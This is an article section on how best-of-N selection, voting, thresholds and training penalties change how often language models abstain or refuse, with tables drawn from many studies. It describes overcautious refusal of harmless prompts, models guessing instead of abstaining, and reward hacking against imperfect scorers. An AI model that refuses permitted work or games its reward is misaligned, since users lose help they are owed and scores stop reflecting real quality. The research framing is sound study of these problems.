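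| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Raw filter | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
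| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer mistakes on them. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the calibrated filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. A scorer that better separates right from wrong answers can withhold fewer answers and still meet the same standard.

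On NQ-Open, all the methods did worse than a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had calibrated them on TriviaQA and reused the settings without recalibrating. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and an error rate above 35% loses points. So a calibration can fail on new questions as well as at a new N.

Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct, because the automatic grader required an exact match with a reference answer. A person reviewed 62 responses that the grader had marked wrong and found that 40 were correct. The sample wasn't representative, so the grader's overall error rate is unknown. Correcting the reviewed labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA but brought it close to zero on NQ-Open. A selector trained on the grader's uncorrected labels may also learn to withhold correct answers with unusual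 wording.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) show the effect of letting any answer beat an abstention. They trained a small model on logic puzzles with L = 1, so that it abstained on some of them. They then asked it each puzzle up to 64 times and returned the first response that wasn't an abstention. This procedure doesn't use a verifier to rank the answers, but it treats abstentions the same way correctness-only scoring does.

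Abstention fell from 19.5% with one attempt to 0.5% with up to 64, a survival ratio of about 0.03. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong or unusable responses rose from 3% to 7%. Of the 19 percentage points of abstention removed, 15 became correct answers and 4 became wrong or unusable responses. With a penalty of L = 1, the average score rises from 0.745 to 0.855, but with L = 9 it falls from 0.505 to 0.295. The break-even penalty is 3.75, below which most users should prefer fewer abstentions.

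A second procedure gave a less favourable trade-off. Mohamadi and colleagues put competition maths problems to a series of models trained with progressively smaller penalties for mistakes, again returning the first answer. Adding the last model, which was trained with no penalty, cut abstentions from 4.60% to 0.07%. Correct answers rose by 1.43 points and wrong ones by 3.10. The abstentions that remained after four models were therefore mostly warranted, even if a mistake is penalised no more than a correct answer is rewarded.

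### What training shows about scoring schemes

Training experiments show which behaviour a scoring scheme favours once a system optimises for it, but they don't measure how selection changes a pool of candidate responses. Training also affects how many abstentions the pool contains before selection.

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers is often not enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 questions with an "I don't know" option and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 99% chance of being right. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained at any penalty, though they got 6% to 36% wrong. On harder questions in graduate-level science, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8%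 at 100 points. Newer models may respond better, but with models like the ones tested, a pool of 16 responses would usually contain no abstention to select, so the system would have to add one itself.

Putting the penalty into training worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of maths problems, with a different L each time:

| L in training | Chance of being right needed to answer | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
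|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising L from 0 to 1 nearly halved the number of mistakes and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one point. Apparently, training that rewarded only correct answers had led the model to guess when it was uncertain, and those guesses were almost always wrong.

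Terven and colleagues found a similar gap in an earlier phase of their work. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B with credit only for correct answers and another with a penalty for mistakes, then scored both at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. The correctness-only version averaged −0.133 on TriviaQA and −0.347 on NQ-Open, while the version trained with a penalty averaged +0.034 and −0.037.

It is less clear whether training the model works better than filtering its answers. In the main experiment of Terven and colleagues, the learned selector gave a reliable improvement, but none of the three changes to the training method did. One obstacle they point out is that their method reinforces responses that score better than others to the same question, so if every sampled response is an answer, the penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally and has no effect. Mohamadi and colleagues found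 that their trained models did better than a filter on a model's stated confidence. At L = 10 the two made about the same share of mistakes, but the trained models answered 62.9% of problems correctly, compared with only 42.7% for the filter. These results don't contradict each other, because the first filter used a separately trained scorer and the second relied on the model's own stated confidence.

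A penalty can also overshoot. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. Before this training it was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the penalty at which answering and abstaining pay equally on average is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it with penalties on either side of that value:

| Penalty | Accuracy needed to answer | Abstention after training |
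|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At 2.93 the model kept answering because training also improved its maths, raising its accuracy above the required 75% within 40 steps. At 9.38 its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the required 90%, and it stopped answering. By the end it abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight samples before training, where abstention was clearly unwarranted. A selection rule with a good verifier could still release answers to the easy questions, because it applies the threshold to each question separately.

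Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, saw a similar jump when they varied the reward for abstaining and kept the penalty for mistakes at 1. On medical questions, a 2-billion-parameter model went from never abstaining at a reward of −0.5 to always abstaining at +0.3. At +0.3, answering is worthwhile only with at least a 65% chance of being right, and the model had been right about half the time. A 4-billion-parameter model was more selective at +0.3, abstaining on 41% of questions while wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely abstained, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

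In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. The usual +1, 0 and −1 scheme gives every abstention 0. They instead give an abstention 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempts at the question that are correct. Abstaining therefore earns +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. An attempt is worth 2p̂ − 1 on average, so the break-even point is still 50%, but the incentive to make the better choice is stronger when p̂ is close to 0 or 1.

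Adding this value directly to the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. The method scores each response against the group average, so a higher reward for abstaining raised that average and reduced the credit for correct answers. Pan and colleagues therefore add the adjustment after that comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version had better abstention quality than the fixed scheme on 17 of 31 test sets, with nearly equal accuracy. The gain is small and comes from a single training run, and results on some test sets were worse.

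### Questions that have no answer

Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer that the model might not find. Some questions can't be answered by anyone, because they leave out a necessary fact or assume something false. Every definite answer to such a question is wrong, so an ideal correctness verifier would score all the answers at 0. With a real verifier, the ranking would depend on its errors, and the wrong answer with the highest score would be selected.

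*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) ranks abstaining below a wrong answer on answerable questions and above any answer on unanswerable ones. On an answerable question, its training reward gives "I don't know" −1 and a wrong answer 0. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing, and anything else earns 0. Used as a scoring rule for best-of-N, this reward would remove abstentions on answerable questions even more firmly than correctness-only scoring does, and keep them on unanswerable ones. It works only if the question has already been classified as answerable or unanswerable, which may be the hardest part.

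*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) studies a smaller version of the problem, in which a model chooses among three candidates or "None". The usual rule picks "None" only if it has the highest probability. The alternative rule rejects all three candidates whenever the probability of "None" reaches a threshold, even if one of the candidates is more probable. If "None" has a probability of 0.35 and the best candidate 0.40, the usual rule returns the candidate, while a threshold of 0.30 rejects it. The researchers set the threshold on 20 problems, each with one set of candidates that included the right answer and one that didn't.

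No published test seems to directly measure how reward models or verifiers score an abstention against a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The closest measurement for judges is Pasch's finding that replies citing a lack of ability or data lost most of their comparisons, though many of the prompts probably had answers.

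## How the selection rule changes the outcome

A selection rule picks one response from a pool of scored candidates. Different rules can pick different responses from the same pool, so the choice of rule can determine whether the user sees an abstention.

Suppose a system samples ten responses to a factual question, and a scorer rates each from 0 to 1. The scores are hypothetical.

| Response | Samples | Score of each | Total score |
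|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here is what six rules do with this pool:

| Rule | What the system returns |
|---|---|
| Highest score (best-of-10) | C |
| Plurality vote, abstentions counted | "I don't know" |
| Plurality vote, abstentions dropped first | A |
| Vote weighted by score | B |
| Soft best-of-N, temperature 0.2 | B 43% of the time, C 35%, A 14%, "I don't know" 7% |
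| Highest score, if it is at least 0.9 | "I don't know", supplied by the system |

The last rule abstains because no candidate reaches its minimum score of 0.9. It would abstain even if none of the ten candidates contained "I don't know". With a minimum of 0.75, it would return C.

Researchers have measured how often a system abstains or withholds an answer under some voting and threshold rules. Experiments on soft, regularised and pessimistic selection measured only the quality or accuracy of the chosen responses, so the effects on caution described below are inferred from the formulas.

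### Counting votes

A voting system groups candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer a with the largest total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the answer given by candidate i, and the bracketed term is 1 if that answer matches a and 0 otherwise. In a plurality vote, often called self-consistency, every weight $w_i$ is 1. In a score-weighted vote, $w_i$ is the candidate's score.

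With weighting, the outcome again depends on how the scorer rates abstentions. The four abstentions in the example would each need to score above 0.35 to beat B. If a verifier gives every abstention 0, no number of them can outweigh an answer with a positive score.

A plurality vote ignores scores, so a biased scorer can't affect it. But it makes the model's most common response even more common. Suppose a model abstains in 60% of its samples and otherwise always gives the same answer. A vote among 15 samples then selects an abstention 79% of the time, while a scorer that ranks abstentions last would select one only 0.05% of the time. If the model abstains in 40% of its samples, the vote selects an abstention only 21% of the time. Abstentions can win with less than half the votes if the answers differ from one another, as they do in the ten-sample pool. This probably helps warranted abstentions,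 since a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to guess inconsistently.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the same magnifying effect on right and wrong answers. Two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Compared with taking a single sample, voting among 64 lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because accuracy rose a lot on a few questions. When a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to be selected. Voting would remove abstentions in the same way when they are slightly less common than a wrong answer.

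Bahuguna drops samples that contain no recognisable answer before counting votes. This had little effect in the experiment, because fewer than 2% of either model's samples lacked an answer. It would have a large effect with a model that abstains in 40% of its samples, because the system could abstain only if every sample was an abstention.

Some voting rules also require a minimum level of agreement. In one comparison in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), the system samples seven responses, answers if at least four make the same claim, and otherwise abstains. A majority requirement would also cause an abstention in the ten-sample pool, since A has three of ten votes, or three of six if the abstentions are dropped.

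This kind of rule relies on wrong answers varying between samples, but models often repeat the same wrong answer. On the questions where Bahuguna's models' answers were most consistent, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses this problem for medical questions by presenting evidence against a unanimous answer and checking whether the answer changes. After calibration, the system answered 55.3% of the questions that had produced a unanimous vote and withheld answers to the rest. Its observed error rate was 9.0%, against a limit of 15%.

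Voting is harder with long responses, because no two are identical. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) vote on passages instead. Their method lines up several responses to find wording they share, and a second language model groups the remaining passages by meaning. It keeps passages that appear in a large enough share of the responses, and the second model joins them into readable text. On questions with no valid answer, this raised the abstention rate by up to 56% and cut the hallucination rate by up to 58%.

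That is probably the closest published measurement of how combining samples affects abstention. The system could abstain even when none of the original responses had, because invented details tend to differ between samples and so drop out. But the second model was also told to abstain if the remaining passages were too fragmented to make sense, so the agreement rule wasn't the only cause of the abstentions.

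### Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule that usually picks a high-scoring candidate but gives the others a chance. It returns candidate i with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j/\lambda}}$$

where $s_i$ is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature. (This is separate from the temperature used when sampling text.) As λ approaches 0, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows, it approaches a random draw from the pool. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that reversing the sign takes the rule towards returning the worst candidate.

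In the ten-sample pool, the chance of returning "I don't know" is 0.6% at λ = 0.1, 7% at λ = 0.2 and 31% at λ = 1. As λ increases, the chance approaches but never reaches 40%, the share of abstentions in the pool. Soft selection can therefore reduce the loss of caution when the scorer ranks cautious responses last, but it can't make them more common than they are in the pool.

It makes a larger difference when cautious responses have a good average score but little variation. Take the earlier example in which half of all samples are refusals that score exactly 0.5, while the answers' scores follow a standard normal distribution. Best-of-16 returned a refusal only 7% of the time, and the share falls towards zero as N grows. With soft selection it settles at a fixed value instead. For very large N, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the limiting distribution, in which each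 response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{s/\lambda}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The refusal share in this example is then

$$\frac{e^{0.5/\lambda}}{e^{0.5/\lambda} + e^{1/(2\lambda^2)}}$$

The figure is 27% at λ = 0.5, 50% at λ = 1 and 53% at λ = 2. At high temperatures the average scores of the two groups matter most, so the refusals keep their advantage, but at low temperatures the upper tails of the scores matter more.

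Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested whether soft selection also improves quality. They call this "hedging", meaning that the system relies less on the score, not that responses use hedged wording. They trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which they treated as the true standard. In runs where best-of-N eventually lowered the true reward, soft selection with a tuned temperature reached the peak and avoided the fall. In a separate simulation, the scorer misjudged only the 5% of responses it rated highest. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection still achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N.

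They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as selection gets stronger. If a scorer ranks warranted refusals last but the true standard values them, true reward on harmful prompts might fall from the start. It would then be best to pick a response from the pool at random.

Finding the right temperature requires some measurements of true reward, which a stronger and more expensive judge can supply. Tuning with those measurements helps cautious responses only if the judge gives them high scores. If the judge also scores confident answers higher, tuning could lower the temperature and remove more abstentions.

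### Favouring typical responses

Reward hacking often involves unusual responses that the scorer overrates, so several rules favour candidates that resemble the rest of the pool. Minimum-Bayes-risk selection does this without a scorer. It returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to all the candidates. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combine that average with a reward model's score. Their rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

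$$s_i + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y_i, y_j)$$

where U measures the similarity of two responses and β sets how much similarity counts. With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and with a very large β it is minimum-Bayes-risk selection.

If U is 1 for identical responses and 0 for different ones, each response's average similarity in the ten-sample pool is its share of the pool, from 0.4 for "I don't know" to 0.1 for C. The rule returns C until β reaches 1, B until β reaches 2.5 and "I don't know" after that. If only one of the ten responses had been an abstention and the scorer had still given it the lowest score, no value of β would have returned it. The rule should therefore protect cautious responses only when they are common in the pool.

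Real systems usually compare responses by meaning, which may favour refusals. Howard and colleagues observed that refusals share a structure, so they may resemble one another more than answers do. Suppose two refusals have a similarity of 1, two answers 0.6, and a refusal and an answer 0.2. Refusals then have the highest average similarity once they make up more than a third of the pool. The system would then return an unwarranted refusal to a harmless prompt even if most samples had answered it.

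Jinnai and colleagues confirmed that their similarity term favours central responses. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and represented each response's meaning as a point in space. The correlation between average similarity and distance from the centre was between −0.57 and −0.85, depending on how many dimensions they used. The combined rule beat best-of-N in most of their tests, which covered general instructions and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They scored the results with a stronger reward model and did not report how many responses were refusals.

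With two of the three reward models, the best β was 20 to 40 times as high for harmlessness prompts as for helpfulness prompts. These reward models were apparently less useful for choosing among responses to harmful requests, so selection worked better when it relied more on what the language model usually said. If the language model usually refused, this would have protected refusals.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain that such rules work because regularising the choice corresponds to maximising the worst-case score over a set of possible scoring errors. They also propose a simpler rule that regularises by sentence length, which outperformed the earlier methods in their experiments. Because refusals tend to be short, a length term could change how many are selected, regardless of whether they were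 warranted.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize responses that the reward model may not score reliably. They call the method "caution", but it is caution about trusting the reward model's score, so a confident wrong answer gets no penalty if it looks familiar.

The method works as follows:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of a response at a chosen layer. Call it T.
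2. Train a smaller network to predict T from the text, using typical responses from the language model. Call its prediction P.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between P and T. The prediction should be accurate for familiar responses and poor for unfamiliar ones.
4. Return the candidate with the highest adjusted score:

$$s_i - \lambda\,\lVert P_i - T_i \rVert^2$$

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

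| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline at large N on GSM8K. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Formatting appears to be one reason. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution near the top of 1,000 candidates even though it didn't follow the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct solution that followed the format rose from 976th place to first.

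All these tests used reasoning problems with a right answer. Yu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to safety tasks but didn't test this, and the rule could either penalise or favour cautious responses. A predictor trained on worked maths solutions would probably penalise "I don't know" because it is unlike the training data. The rule could also penalise a rare refusal in a pool of fluent answers. But if the training data included many refusals, their formulaic wording might make them especially easy to predict, and the rule would then favour them. A developer could check by measuring the average penalty for each kind of cautious response before using the rule.

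### Requiring an acceptable score

Soft, regularised and pessimistic selection rules can return an abstention only if one of the candidates is an abstention. Adding a minimum score lets the system abstain whenever every candidate scores below it, but an ordinary reward model's scores are only relative, so there is no natural place to set the minimum.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by changing the question put to annotators. Instead of having to choose the better response, an annotator can reject all of them. The reward model then learns scores R for which the chance of choosing response i is

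$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents rejecting everything, an option whose score is fixed at 0. Annotators shown only one response, with a positive score, would therefore accept it more often than reject it. The standard can vary by prompt, since people may tolerate more mistakes in a poem than in a dosage.

Zero is still too low a threshold when N is large. Suppose 95% of candidates for difficult prompts score below 0. A single candidate passes 5% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 81% of the time, often because of a scoring error. Rho and Lee raise the threshold to compensate. If F(τ) is the share of candidates for difficult prompts that score at or below τ, they choose the threshold for N candidates so that

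$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

With the threshold raised to account for N, the best of N candidates passes as often as a single candidate would at a threshold of 0. In the example, only the top 0.16% of candidates would pass at N = 32. The system generates 16 candidates, returns the best if it passes, and otherwise generates 16 more and applies a higher threshold. It can abstain if nothing passes.

| | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Up to 32, rising threshold |
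|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Share of acceptable responses accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also withheld many good responses. Under the earlier scoring scheme (+1, 0 and −L), it has the higher total only when L is above about 3.3. The drop in false acceptances depended on raising the threshold. When Rho and Lee used the same two-batch procedure with a threshold of 0, it accepted 225 unacceptable responses, slightly more than best-of-32 did.

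The experiment used a very simple setting, in which a language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews and a response was acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. The annotators were simulated. The experiment shows that a rising threshold can control how often a system returns a poor response, but it doesn't show how well people's judgements of acceptability would capture warranted caution.

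A threshold can't correct a scorer that gives bad responses high scores. If a harmful answer passes the threshold, the system will return it over any number of lower-scoring refusals.

### When best-of-N is the best rule

Best-of-N may seem hard to defend after so many alternatives, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is close to optimal by one common measure. The measure is win rate, the chance that the returned response y is truly better than a fresh sample y′ from the model, with ties counting as half a win:

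$$\Pr\big(r^*(y) > r^*(y')\big) + \tfrac12\Pr\big(r^*(y) = r^*(y')\big)$$

Here r* is the true reward. Let ε be the average disagreement between the scorer and r* about which of two random samples is better. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N with an ideal system and show that its win rate falls short by at most a constant times

$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

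The first term measures the loss from reward hacking and grows with N. The second measures how much more likely the ideal system is to produce certain responses than the sampled model is, and it shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to include those responses. A well-chosen N balances the two. Every method based on sampling and scoring provably faces nearly the same limit on some tasks, so a more complicated rule can't offer a much better general guarantee.

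This is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues, including Block, that best-of-N is suboptimal, because the two papers concern different goals. Huang and colleagues measured average true reward, and proposed a rule that limits how far the returned responses can drift from the model's usual output. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block show that this rule can do much worse than their own rule on win rate.

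The difference matters for rare but important warnings. Suppose 1% of a model's responses mention a dangerous drug interaction and are worth 1,000 points each, while the other 99% are worth between 0 and 1 point. A system that always returns the warning has a win rate of 99.5%. A system that always returns the best response without the warning still has a win rate of 99%, even though its response is worth at most 1 point instead of 1,000. Sriraman and Block say of their proof that best-of-N can be optimal for one measure and not the other because rare outputs with a high reward have little effect on win rate.

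They also propose a rule that stops reward hacking from getting worse at large N by drawing at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, where M stays fixed as N grows. If the model refuses 90% of the time and the scorer ranks every refusal last, drawing from the top fifth of a very large pool returns a refusal 50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for best-of-64. Drawing from the top sixteenth would return almost no refusals. So the rule can preserve a large majority of refusals, but only if the developer chooses a small M.

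Win rate also depends on who judges the responses. Users in Pasch's study rarely voted for ethical refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time, and the judges always prefer an answer. A scorer that perfectly matches their preferences ranks every refusal last, so best-of-16 returns a refusal only when all 16 samples are refusals, about once in 65,000 attempts. The system would have an excellent win rate because it had removed nearly all the warranted refusals.

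## Safety filters combined with reward ranking

The selection rules described so far rank candidates by a single score. Developers who worry about harmful answers often keep separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and then have to decide how to combine them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method that several later ones build on. It trains a reward model on people's comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgements of harm. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

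Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages, and the system samples four responses. The scores are made up.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for installing spyware | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| General tips on getting into an unlocked phone | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Refusal that suggests how to raise the worry with the partner | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 0 |

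A weighted sum scores each candidate as helpfulness minus harm times a weight λ. A switch ranks candidates by a safety score when the prompt looks risky and by helpfulness otherwise. A filter discards every candidate above a harm limit and ranks the rest by helpfulness. The switch in the table below is the one Meta used for Llama 2, with 1 minus harm as the safety score.

| Rule | Response returned |
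|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | Spyware instructions |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Phone tips |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Refusal with suggestions |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | Flat refusal |
| Switch, prompt tagged as risky | Flat refusal |
| Switch, prompt not tagged | Phone tips |
| Filter at 0.4, then helpfulness | Phone tips |
| Filter at 0.2, then helpfulness | Refusal with suggestions |

The flat refusal passes both filters and comes last among the responses that pass. A filter removes some of the responses competing with a refusal, but the reward model still selects between the refusal and the others that pass.

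### Choosing the weight

Under a weighted sum, a refusal with helpfulness $r_R$ and cost $c_R$ beats an answer with helpfulness $r_A$ and cost $c_A$ when

$$r_A - r_R < \lambda\,(c_A - c_R)$$

The right-hand side should be large on harmful prompts, where answers have much higher cost scores than refusals, and small on harmless ones. A single weight λ can therefore keep warranted refusals and drop unwarranted ones without anyone classifying the prompt. If λ is very large, though, tiny differences in cost score determine which response is selected, and a flat refusal can beat a good answer that the cost model rates as slightly riskier.

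Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calibrate λ to the smallest value that keeps the average cost within a limit the developer chooses. Their method samples 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, then calculates the average cost under a soft selection rule that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, where β controls how strongly scores affect the choice. Raising λ never raises this average, so a binary search finds the right λ quickly. To allow for calibration error, Chittepu and colleagues use a λ near the top of the plausible range.

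They then applied the weight in best-of-20. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results for different limits were:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

At a limit of −4, a refusal whose cost is 2 points lower than an answer's can be up to 1.2 points less helpful and still be selected. At −4.5, it can be 35 points less helpful, so helpfulness hardly affects the choice. No weight meets a limit of −5, because the selected response must be one that the model wrote.

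Chittepu and colleagues scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with separate reward and cost models, but didn't count refusals. Among the methods that leave the language model unchanged, the calibrated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. With λ = 0 the selected responses were highly harmful, and a weight above the calibrated one reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the result would look much the same if part of the improvement appeared only when responses were scored by reward and cost models like those used for selection.

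*Certifiable Safe RLHF* offers a variant that ignores differences in cost among responses that are already safe enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$r_i - \lambda\,\max(0,\; c_i - d)$$

where d is the cost limit. In the example about the partner's messages, setting d to 0.05 makes the refusal with suggestions beat the flat refusal however large λ is, because neither pays a penalty. With ten candidates, this approach returned safe responses more than 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the earlier Safe RLHF method. Penalising only costs above the limit should mean fewer unwarranted refusals than a plain weighted sum with the same λ, since a refusal gains nothing by being safer than a safe answer.

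### Letting the safety score take over

Meta's switch dates from 2023, when it trained the Llama 2 chat models by reinforcement learning. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the combined reward as

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the score from a safety reward model (higher is safer), and $R_h$ is the score from a helpfulness model. The second condition is meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts that nobody tagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the same rates held on untagged prompts, the other 45% of unsafe responses would be ranked by helpfulness alone.

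If used for best-of-N, this formula could also rank refusals to untagged prompts below unsafe responses. For example, a flat refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would rank below a response that the safety model had identified as unsafe with a score of 0.10. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains agents that search the web, avoids this on its safety prompts by giving every unsafe output the same negative score and every safe output its helpfulness score. A refusal then ranks above any output identified as unsafe, as long as the refusal's helpfulness score isn't negative.

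On tagged prompts, the outcome depends on which responses the safety model learned to score as safe, and these need not be refusals. The annotation guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that also process images, assigns a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a next step or tries to reduce the harm, and scores of 2 and 3 require detailed reasoning. A scorer trained on such ratings could rank "I can't help with that" below a long, careful response, even when safety is the only criterion.

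Llama 2's results concern a trained model, so they show the effect of the reward only indirectly. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and the rate rose as Meta added more safety training data.

### A hard limit compared with a weighted sum

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, argue that a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety needlessly rewards safe answers for being even safer. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts a harm score from it as the model generates text. It gives a very large penalty to any response that uses up its budget and ranks the rest by helpfulness alone. The system generates text in blocks of 32 tokens and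 keeps the best quarter of its partial responses after each block. It can also use a small trained network, the critic, to predict which partial responses will stay within budget.

They also added the same hard limit to ordinary best-of-N, so the limit can be compared directly with a weighted sum. Best-of-N chose from 500 candidates for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and from 200 for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. "Safe" is the share of responses that stayed within budget.

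| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: average cost | Alpaca: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: average cost | Beaver: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
| Best-of-N, weighted sum (λ = 5) | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% |
| Best-of-N, hard limit | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

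In best-of-N, the weighted sum had a lower average cost than the hard limit for both models but left more responses over budget. An average can fall because very safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. Chittepu and colleagues' limit also applies to an average. The hard limit also gave higher rewards. If flat refusals tend to have the lowest costs and helpfulness scores, the weighted sum probably returned more of them, but Ji and colleagues don't report refusal rates.

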